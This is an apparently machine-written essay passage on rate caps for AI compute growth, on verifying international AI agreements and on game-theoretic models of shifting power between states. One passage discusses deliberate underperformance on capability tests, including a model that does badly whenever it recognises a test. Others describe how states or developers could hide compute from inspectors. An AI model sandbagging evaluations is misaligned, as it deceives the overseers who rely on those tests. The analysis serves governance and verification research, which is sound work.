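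Amodei's design partly addresses this criticism. He would exempt smaller companies, and Mynavi News reports that officials would have to follow clear procedures before blocking a model. The waiting period would also hurt the leading companies most, because they couldn't use their best models while others caught up. However, a smaller company would come under the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok rejects the charge for another reason, arguing that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while the debate about AI is public and voters are wary of the industry. The leaked bill weakens his argument, since Anthropic had been promoting its terms to Congress before the public saw them.

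### China and the purpose of the limits

Chinese state media treated the September essay as hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times as calling it an attempt to curb China's development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", much as Tirpitz saw Churchill's naval holiday. Amodei's terms lend some support to the newspaper's reading. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he presents the slowdown as possible without giving up the American lead. Mowshowitz identifies the three bills that Amodei asks Congress to pass as the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which concern controls on chips.

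None of the proposals aims to preserve bargaining between states. The July signatories came closest, since they wrote about pressure on countries as well as companies and wanted an international effort, but they wanted to use the extra time for safety measures, security and oversight. Amodei wants it for alignment research, and OpenAI wants people to stay in control of AI. In both companies' plans, other countries matter mainly as competitors. Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. The answer would show whether Amodei's objection to stopping is mainly about China or about stopping itself.

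The waiting period could nevertheless be useful in talks between governments. The same number of days could apply to both countries, so they would not first have to agree on a ratio between their stocks of chips, as Britain and Germany failed to do with their fleets. The side gaining most from automated research would also lose more progress by waiting, which would slightly reduce the shift in power. But each government would have to know when the other's companies had finished training a model and which models they were using for research.

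## What inspectors would have to measure

Each government would need evidence that the other was keeping to the agreed pace. Two studies from July 2025 examine how to get it: *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the American research organisation RAND, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, led from the Oxford Martin School. Both concentrate on rules for particular models and training runs, such as a maximum number of FLOP, and these are easier to check than a limit on growth.

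### Baselines and repeated measurements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fixed ceiling. Its draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be a violation, whatever the developer trained in earlier years. Under a rate cap, the parties must first agree on a baseline, and inspectors must then measure the same quantity in the same way every period and compare the readings.

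A party whose growth is capped gains by overstating its baseline. If it has 100 units of compute and persuades inspectors that it has 130, its limit after three years of 58 percent annual growth is about 513 units instead of 394. It has a reason to exaggerate at the start and understate later, whereas under a fixed ceiling it gains only by understating. Nardo's formula removes the reason to exaggerate because it ties the limit to the date rather than to what each party has.

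Every comparison also uses two measurements, each with its own error. Suppose inspectors can measure compute to within 20 percent. A party that grew by exactly 58 percent could appear to have grown by anything from 5 to 137 percent, so after one year inspectors could not reliably tell it from a party that had doubled its compute. The gap between the two parties widens if the cheating continues, as the table shows for a party that starts with 100 units.

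| Years since baseline | Permitted compute | Actual compute, doubling yearly | Actual ÷ permitted | Share the party must hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 200 | 1.27 | 21% |
| 2 | 250 | 400 | 1.60 | 38% |
| 3 | 394 | 800 | 2.03 | 51% |

After three years, the cheating party would have about twice the permitted compute. With measurement errors of 20 percent, an honest party could appear to have at most 1.5 times its limit, so a typical measurement would reveal the cheating in the second year. By then the cheating party would be a year ahead of schedule.

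This works only if inspectors compare each reading with the original baseline. If they compared it with the previous year's reading, the cheat would show growth of about 2 each year against a permitted 1.58, which is within the margin of error, and each year's excess would become part of the next year's starting point.

Inspectors would therefore often have ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could ask for clarification, then investigate particular sites or staff, then use more intrusive methods, and in extreme cases demand that the other side switch off some of its clusters during the inquiry. These measures would supply some of the steps between protest and destruction that a critic found missing from Plan A.

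### Chips owned

Chips are the easiest thing to count. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that an Nvidia H100 uses about as much power as an average home. A data centre with 50,000 of them therefore uses as much as a town. Companies usually announce such sites, and inspectors can look for the rest in satellite images.

Inspectors can also follow new chips from the factory. Scher cautiously estimates that about three factories in the world make all the logic dies, the parts of AI chips that do the calculating. Inspectors could register everything that leaves those factories. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors then check the location and owner of random samples of chips until the end of the chips' lives. Checking for that long matters for a rate cap because a party could report old chips as scrapped, keep them, and buy new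 ones to replace them.

The baseline is the weak point, because chips sold before the register began have no such trail. Small data centres are also much harder to find. In the draft treaty that Scher describes, anyone with more than about eight H100s, worth $200,000 to $300,000, would have to declare them. He hopes that most owners would comply, but is unsure how a foreign government could confirm it. Harack and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would need to find the small sites too.

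Hiding a large site requires other people's help. Baker and colleagues note that a government that built a data centre underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and that company's employees could reveal the project. A party could also rent chips in a country outside the agreement, so the register would have to cover every country with large data centres.

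If the treaty limits only how many chips each side owns, inspectors need to collect declarations and search for undeclared clusters, but they can ignore what the chips are doing. However, a company that used a tenth of its chips for training could increase its training compute up to tenfold without buying more chips.

### Compute used in a training run

The compute in a run is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the length of the run, times utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Inspectors can count chips and hours fairly easily, but utilisation is harder to measure. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the task, the hardware and the software, and about 50 percent is common in training.

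100,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30 percent utilisation and 3.8 × 10²⁶ at 50 percent. A developer that achieved 50 percent but claimed 30 would have used 1.67 times as much compute as it reported, a larger increase than a 58 percent cap allows in a year.

Power meters provide more information. If P(t) is the power that the chips draw at time t, and e(t) is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, then

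total operations = ∫ P(t) e(t) dt.

Inspectors can measure P, but e depends on the type of calculation and the chips' clock speed, temperature and wear. Several uses of the chips could therefore produce the same power reading, and the owner can choose which one to declare.

Baker and colleagues use two servers to show how an owner could hide work even when power readings match the declaration. The first server can do either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and the second can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The owner does 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, but declares 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. Both power readings fit the declaration, so half the work stays hidden. Inspectors could reject declarations that divide the work so inefficiently.

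Inspectors could apply the same principle to whole runs by assuming every developer uses its chips about as efficiently as possible and treating leftover chip time as unexplained. This would catch the developer that claimed 30 percent, but also cast suspicion on an honest developer that really was inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such a developer technical help, but if the agreement were between the United States and China, that would mean transferring technology to a rival.

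To check that a declared run took place, inspectors could re-run random segments on their own chips and see whether they get roughly the same results. Developers may be able to fake results that pass this test, and researchers have not yet found a complete defence. Devices called network taps could also record samples of the data that chips exchange. Training across many chips requires constant communication, much more than running finished models does, so Scher suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips to make large training runs inefficient. Better methods of distributed training would make this limit less effective.

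Chips could provide the most exact record by signing a certificate for each task they perform. Current chips are not secure enough against an owner with a government's resources. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

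They expect outside devices such as meters and taps to be most useful early in an agreement, when a small undeclared fraction of compute does little harm. As chips multiply and methods improve, the same fraction becomes more dangerous.

The parties would also have to define a training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether to count only the compute used for pretraining or also that used for later training and for running the finished model. Developers could shift work into any stage the definition left out.

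### Algorithmic progress

Better methods leave very little physical trace, since a new algorithm takes up almost no space.

Inspectors could measure the gain from better training methods by training one small model with last year's methods and another with this year's until both reach the same score, then comparing the compute used. But the developer would decide which methods to hand over. Epoch AI estimates that better methods triple effective compute each year. At that rate, if the developer held back two years of gains and used them all in one run, effective compute would jump ninefold, although inspectors had seen only slow progress in every earlier test.

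Regulators could instead estimate the gain by testing finished models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting a compute limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. It also suggests adding a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

Such corrections come after the improvement. Scholefield and colleagues review one proposal for governments to meet at least once a year to reconsider the limit, and another that recommends revising it as often as every couple of months. If methods improve threefold a year, a limit revised yearly becomes three times too loose just before each revision, while one revised every two months becomes only about 1.2 times too loose.

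The remaining source of evidence is the companies' staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Inspectors could interview staff and reward whistleblowers. To protect those who talk, a treaty could require companies to send employees to the inspectors' office regularly, for visits of equal length, so that employers could not tell who had disclosed anything.

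These methods need little preparation, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A government could confine a forbidden project to a small, closely watched team, and AI systems that automate research will reduce the number of people who know about it. Scher calls the ban on AI research one of the weak points of his plan because it is hard to verify. Checking that research goes no faster than an agreed speed would be even harder, because inspectors would have to judge how much the researchers had learned.

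Baker and colleagues argue that an inspection system is about as reliable as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the route least likely to be discovered. To enforce a limit on effective compute, inspectors would have to measure chips, runs and methods. Enforcement could therefore be no more reliable than the inspectors' knowledge of methods, unless developers published everything, as in Plan A.

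### Capability tests as a yardstick

If the limit applied to capability itself, inspectors would not have to measure methods separately. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is about 6.5 times the lower, a gap of 2.7 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, in line with recent estimates, that gap equals about 11 months of progress.

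Inspectors could not enforce a yearly cap with an interval that wide. If a treaty allowed one doubling a year, a single measurement could not distinguish a party at its limit from one more than two years ahead of schedule. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to measure how long each one takes a person, so tasks that last weeks are slow and expensive to prepare.

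Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is steadier, though old scores can change when Epoch adds new results because it estimates all models' scores together. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that difference equals about ten days of progress, so revisions of that size would matter little to a yearly cap. The parties could avoid most of the problem by calculating the baseline and the latest score from the same edition.

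Deliberate underperformance is a bigger threat. A developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, or set up the testing so that the model scored below its best. A score five points below the model's real ability would hide about four months of progress. The incentive is reversed when the baseline is set, and a developer could inflate its first score by training on the test questions. Keeping the questions secret would make that harder, but a model could still underperform whenever it recognised a test.

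According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A cap relies on a failed test showing that a model is safe, which it does not if the model underperforms on purpose. To detect this, inspectors could compare the score with the compute used in training, the model's perplexity and what customers manage to do with it. A score far below what these suggested would justify a closer look.

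Epoch's index also mostly covers models that outsiders can use, while a treaty would have to cover the ones that companies keep to themselves. Another government might not accept an American nonprofit's choice of tests. The two sides could apply the same statistical method to tests they chose together, but they would have to keep agreeing on new tests as models mastered the old ones.

### What inspection would reveal

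The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes ideal verification as proving that the other side is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. It notes that a scheme acceptable for road traffic data could be impractical for state secrets.

Chip counts would reveal less than the other measurements. Baker and colleagues note that a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. A full register of chips could still be awkward for China because it would show how many smuggled chips Chinese companies use.

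Records of how the chips are used are much more sensitive because they would include training code, data and model weights, which a rival could use directly. Harack and colleagues also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will do secret AI work, and that a treaty may have to cover some of it. Iran's near-total exclusion of inspectors since the 2025 strikes shows how easily a government can come to see inspection as a threat.

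Both studies propose limiting the damage with a jointly secured data centre. In the RAND version, the company's side would guard the building and its connections so that little more than a verdict could leave. The inspectors would supply and protect the chips inside so they could trust that verdict. For a rate cap, the data centre could store last year's reading, compare it with the new one and report only whether growth was within the limit. But a rival government trying to judge how fast power was shifting would probably want the figure itself.

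Even friendly inspection is limited today. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR staff member describes how the organisation prepared its published risk report on leading AI companies. METR had to show in advance that each question was relevant to the risk of misaligned AI, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. The companies could remove whatever they liked, so for months only a small group inside METR could discuss the material. For three weeks, the one employee involved in METR's first exercise with an embedded evaluator could not hint to his manager how it was going.

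The METR writer thinks that Plan A's total research transparency would make checking compliance almost trivial, but that the companies would lose most of their valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. A stricter check on methods would therefore change the balance of power that the cap is meant to preserve.

### Which checks exist today

The table gives the state of the main methods.

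| Check | What it measures | State |
|---|---|---|
| Factory records and chip registers | New chips | Possible with existing methods, but older chips are hard to trace |
| Satellite images and site inspections | Large data centres | Existing methods, but small or hidden sites can escape |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Chips, runs and methods | Available now, with unknown reliability |
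| Power meters and re-running parts of training | Compute used | Research, with problems still unsolved |
| Network taps | Compute used | Research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Certificates from the chips | Compute and methods used | Limited versions exist, but are probably not secure enough |
| Capability tests | Results | In use, but open to deliberate underperformance |

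Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another survey, likewise assumes committed support from key decision-makers. But Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The exceptions they list are $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and funding announced in 2025 that was expected to total $2 million to $10 million.

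Five years of work starting at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2031, after the latest median date that any AI Futures Project member gives for the Automated Coder milestone. A cap that started sooner would have to limit something inspectors can already count, which in practice means chips.

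## Whether a slower pace preserves bargaining room or delays the decisive shift

Supporters of a slower pace expect governments to use the extra years to adjust their deal as power changes, learn more about each other and about AI, and build the inspection bodies they lack today. Critics reply that the weaker side ends up in the same place whether it declines slowly or quickly, because chips and methods keep accumulating while the limit holds and that side has less to bargain with at each new negotiation. If the process ends in a decisive shift, after which the weaker side can win no more concessions, the cap has only delayed that shift.

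### Slow shifts that last for years

Powell's condition compares a state's chance of winning this year with its chance next year, but a declining state can look further ahead. Suppose that the rising state's chance of winning in T years will be p(T). From then on it can insist on at least what a war would give it. The declining state can therefore never collect more than the whole stream of benefits minus that amount, discounted to today. If this is less than it could win by fighting now, no peaceful deal can last, whatever the two sides agree for the years in between. In the model used for Powell's condition, that happens when

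δ^T p(T) − p(now) > d/(1 − d).

With T = 1, this is Powell's condition. In the example where the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.4 to 0.7 in three yearly steps, with δ at 0.95 and d at 0.1, each step is below the threshold of 0.111. Over all three years, however, the left side is 0.95³ × 0.7 − 0.4, or 0.20, which is well above the threshold. At the end of the climb the rising state can insist on 12.6, which is worth 10.8 today and leaves the declining state at most 9.2 out of 20. The declining state would get 10.8 by fighting now, so the three-year climb ends in war even on the most generous terms. Comparing each year only with the next makes the climb look safer than it is. With these numbers, the climb must take at least seven years for peace to hold.

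The longer view also weakens the argument for more rounds of talks. Monthly talks would split a one-year jump from 0.4 to 0.7 into twelve small steps, but the declining state can still add them up, and the left side for the whole year stays at 0.265. Extra rounds help only if the shift itself takes longer.

Krainin (2015) derives a sufficient condition for preventive war and concludes that relatively slow shifts in power can cause a war if they persist, though the war may come only after some delay. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, a shift that fails to meet it can still end in war. A delay can arise in the simple model if the rising state's chance of winning stays at 0.4 for five years and then jumps to 0.7. The declining state does best to collect its share while power is steady and attack just before the jump. Several quiet years under a cap would therefore be weak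 evidence that the cap was preventing war.

Plan A comes close to the limit. On the earlier estimate from compute shares, China's chance of winning a race rises from about 9 to 36 percent over ten years, which makes the left side of the condition 0.127. That is slightly too high if a conflict would destroy 10 percent of what the two sides are fighting over, but low enough if it would destroy 12 percent. Few people would claim to know that percentage precisely enough to tell whether Plan A meets the condition.

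Some slow shifts in power have caused no alarm. Political Violence at a Glance describes the growth of Japan and Germany relative to the United States in the 1980s as mild and gradual, and says that Americans never saw either country as a security threat. But both had chosen not to build powerful armed forces, so we can learn little from the example about a rival whose growth directly increases its military power.

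Delay has some value even if it changes nothing else. In the model, after a shift from 0.4 to 0.7, the declining state loses 0.27 a year once the balance has settled. The present value of that loss is 5.4 if it starts at once and 3.2 if it starts in ten years. The difference is 11 percent of everything the two states are dividing.

### Losing everything without a war

The critics' strongest support comes from a model in which peace holds throughout. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996), two states repeatedly divide a territory, and each state's share determines its odds in a war in the next round. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. War never happens if neither state likes risk for its own sake, the states can divide the territory as finely as they want, and the chance of winning changes with territory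 without sudden jumps. The model also assumes that both states know all the relevant facts.

Under these conditions the proposing state often takes a slice too small to be worth fighting over, then another. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, each slice is

c(1 − δ)²,

where c is the other state's cost of fighting, counted in years of benefit from the whole territory. With c at 2 and δ at 0.95, the slice is half a percentage point a year, and a state that began with half the territory would lose the last of it after about 100 years. If territory had no effect on power, the proposer could take ten points in the first round and nothing afterwards. Knowing that each concession will weaken it makes the other state yield more slowly, but it never stops yielding.

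The outcome depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning. If each additional point of territory raises the chance of winning by two points when the states are close to equal, a state that proposes every division and starts with 55 percent of the territory would absorb its rival in about 35 years. Fearon calls this offence dominance. Under defence dominance, where extra territory changes the odds only a little, almost any starting division leads to a stable and roughly equal one. In that case, a state that gives up territory loses power more slowly than it loses land it values, so it grows more determined to resist.

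These results hold for any bargaining procedure that lets both states fight in each round, as long as the division moves in only one direction over time. The losses from war must also be small enough that each state would prefer fighting to some divisions. Under offence dominance, the results hold only if the starting division lies outside a middle range of fairly equal ones. Inside that range, the outcome depends on the procedure. Under defence dominance, the starting division must not be extreme.

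In AI, governments could be dividing compute. A share of the permitted chips is valuable in itself and also affects how much a country can demand in the next negotiation. Two governments could renegotiate their shares peacefully every year while one gradually lost all its influence, so peace alone would not show that a cap had preserved bargaining room.

War can again occur in the model if the odds of winning jump at some point, as they might for a strategic position such as the Golan Heights. The state that stands to gain must also prefer fighting to living with the current division, and the other must care enough about the future to refuse a small concession that would lose it a lot of power. A slower pace would not help, because even the smallest step across that point would bring the whole jump.

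### How steeply power rises with compute

One of Fearon's curves can connect compute with the chance of winning. Let L be the logarithm (base 10) of the ratio between one side's compute and its rival's. The chance of winning is then an S-curve,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−kL)),

where k is its steepness. The curve is steepest when the two sides are equal, where its slope is k/4. If one side gains g orders of magnitude (OOM) on the other in a year, its chance of winning rises by at most about kg/4. Under a common cap, the gain is largest if one side grows as fast as the cap allows and the other does not grow at all.

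| Steepness k | Chance of winning with twice the rival's compute | Largest shift in a year when one side gains 0.2 OOM | Yearly gain that keeps the shift to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 0.10 | 0.2 OOM (58%) |
| 5 | 82% | 0.24 | 0.08 OOM (20%) |
| 10 | 95% | 0.46 | 0.04 OOM (10%) |

Nardo's limit of 0.2 OOM a year would keep the yearly shift in each side's chance of winning to 0.1 if k, which measures how steeply that chance rises with a compute lead, were 2. If k were 10, the limit would have to be 0.04. Nobody knows k, because no two countries have ever settled a dispute by racing to build advanced AI. The boundary between offence and defence dominance is at a k of about 2.3, where a side's chance of winning equals its share of the compute. So k would determine both how slow a cap has to be and whether repeated talks over compute shares would lead to a balance or to one side's elimination.

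Even a shift of 0.1 a year is too fast if it continues. A climb from 0.4 to 0.7 over seven years, the shortest period compatible with peace in the earlier example, averages about 0.04 a year. Holding the largest yearly shift to that would require a cap of about 0.09 OOM (22 percent) if k is 2, and 0.017 OOM (4 percent) if k is 10.

If a cap held the largest yearly shift in the chance of winning to 0.1, moving from a 10 percent to a 90 percent chance would take at least 11 years, whatever the steepness k. With k at 10 and a gain of 0.2 OOM a year, the same move would take just over two years. Someone who appears to be on Plan A's team gave that deal even odds of lasting ten years. On that estimate, a similar deal would be slightly more likely than not to fail before an 11-year transition ended.

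The ratio of the rivals' compute may also be the wrong measure. If power depends on being first to reach some level of capability, such as recursive self-improvement, the S-curve applies to each side's own compute, and nobody knows where its steep part begins. A cap could then seem harmless for years before a single year's permitted growth decided the outcome. If the curve is very steep, no practical cap on compute growth would make the shift gradual.

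### Fixed ceilings

Some proposals try to prevent the shift instead of slowing it. *Taking control* (2023) recommends that governments set two thresholds of computing power, forbid the development of general AI above the higher one, regulate it between the two, and leave anything below the lower one unregulated. Other proposals would let a joint project go further. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil would let a multinational consortium build models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Bilge would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Progress inside a joint project need not shift power between its members, but they would have to bargain over who controls the project.

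The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and bans research that would make general AI more capable. Without the research ban, a fixed compute ceiling would limit capability growth only to the pace at which researchers improved their methods. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, the effective compute of the largest permitted run will grow by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, more than twice Nardo's rate, and a thousandfold in a little over six years.

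Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances than about the average pace of progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, in one step. If only one of two equal rivals had such an advance, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 85 percent, even at a k of 2. A ban on research addresses this problem directly, but inspectors would find it hard to verify.

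The draft treaty leaves existing chips in use under inspection, and the paper discusses the objection that this makes breakout time too short. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 30 percent of peak speed could finish a training run a hundred times larger than the ceiling in about 39 days. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips so people can go on using current AI, and relies on strong inspection and the political will to stop violators.

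To enforce the ceiling, Scher and colleagues would let any party take "Protective Actions", up to sabotage and airstrikes on AI hardware, as a last resort against anyone who appears to be building superintelligence. The accused party would normally first have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. Other parties would agree not to retaliate for a justified strike, and the treaty's Executive Council would review it afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the 2010 Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. In these cases strong states acted against much weaker ones, so they are little evidence that a weaker state could use the same right against the United States or China.

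### When a limit should end

A ceiling on AI capabilities is temporary if the parties plan to lift it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies how such an agreement should end and finds little guidance in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of these treaties lists criteria for deciding whether its purpose has been achieved. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

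Finke rates a fixed expiry date highly on ease of verification and precedent, but poorly on accuracy, because the date arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Developers who expected no renewal could use the last months to prepare a surge. Conditions based on progress in safety would be more accurate, but they have little precedent. One possible condition is that well-paid testers fail to make a highly capable model produce harmful output, though testers have so far usually succeeded given enough time.

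Finke therefore recommends a limit that lasts five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. Experience under the limit would show how it affects safety research, which is one way delay could produce better information. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the parties could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 percent had shorter notice periods.

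What happens when talks fail matters to the weaker side. Under Finke's plan, the limit expires unless the parties agree to extend it, so a government that expected to win a race could end it by refusing. Iran would have had a similar advantage as the 2015 nuclear deal approached its expiry dates. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the restrictions instead last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Amendments need consensus in an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China, so either could keep the ceiling in place. That protects the more cautious government but gives a frustrated one a stronger reason to cheat, a point Finke also makes about agreements that leave members too little freedom.

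Ending the limit is more dangerous if capacity has built up while it was in force. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, annual sales would be almost 100 times as large after five years. If one of two equal rivals used that increase for training while the other stayed at the old limit, the first rival's chance of winning would jump from 50 to 98 percent, even at a k of 2. Finke envisions raising the limit in gradual steps, which amounts to a rate cap that begins after a freeze. The steps would spread out the shift only if nobody skipped them.

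### Three tests

Whether a limit preserves bargaining room depends largely on whether it covers what shifts the balance of power, whether unused capacity builds up while it is in force, and whether the side losing ground can still put pressure on the other at the next negotiation. The table compares the seven cases and the draft treaty on these three points.

| Limit | Does it cover what moves power? | Does held-back capacity grow? | Can the side losing ground still impose costs? |
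|---|---|---|---|
| British and German naval offers, 1909–1914 | Partly, since British neutrality mattered more than ships | Little | Yes, by resuming construction |
| Iran's enrichment schedule | Mostly, but not know-how | Yes, as unfinished centrifuges and know-how | Yes, but less as breakout time shrinks |
| Nardo's 58 percent limit | No, it misses better methods and the number of chips | Yes | Unclear, because the proposal leaves out enforcement |
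| US diffusion rule | No, American growth was unlimited | Little, since chips would go to other buyers | Hardly |
| Plan A | Mostly | Yes, about 10,000-fold from 2030 to 2040 | Yes, if governments would really destroy data centres |
| AI Futures Project's limits on US companies | Partly, since China is not covered | Yes, as compute serving customers | Yes, by speeding up again |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans | Partly, depending on the measure | Yes, if companies keep buying chips while they wait | Neither plan covers this |
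| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Yes, if the research ban works | Yes, but under inspection | In principle, through Protective Actions |

The tests can conflict. Plan A covers more of what shifts power than any other case, but it lets the most capacity build up. Davidson's alternative of freezing hardware while allowing better methods would let less capacity build up but cover less of what shifts power, since a country can gain from a new method without adding chips.

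Battleships were easier to limit than AI in that neither side could quickly build the ships it had given up, and idle shipyards lost their workers. AI chips can serve customers while a limit is in force and move to training soon after it ends. The Iran nuclear deal's schedule was closer to the AI case, because Iran's 400 unfinished centrifuges of each advanced type would have needed only rotors.

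The third test is the hardest for a rate cap to pass over a long period, because a side that is losing power also loses its means of pressure. Britain, France and Germany began restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, partly because they would lose the power to do so that October. This was a peaceful version of a declining state's choice to act while it still can. So even if the balance of power changes gradually, the weaker side may make the sudden move that a slower pace was meant to prevent if its leverage has an expiry date.
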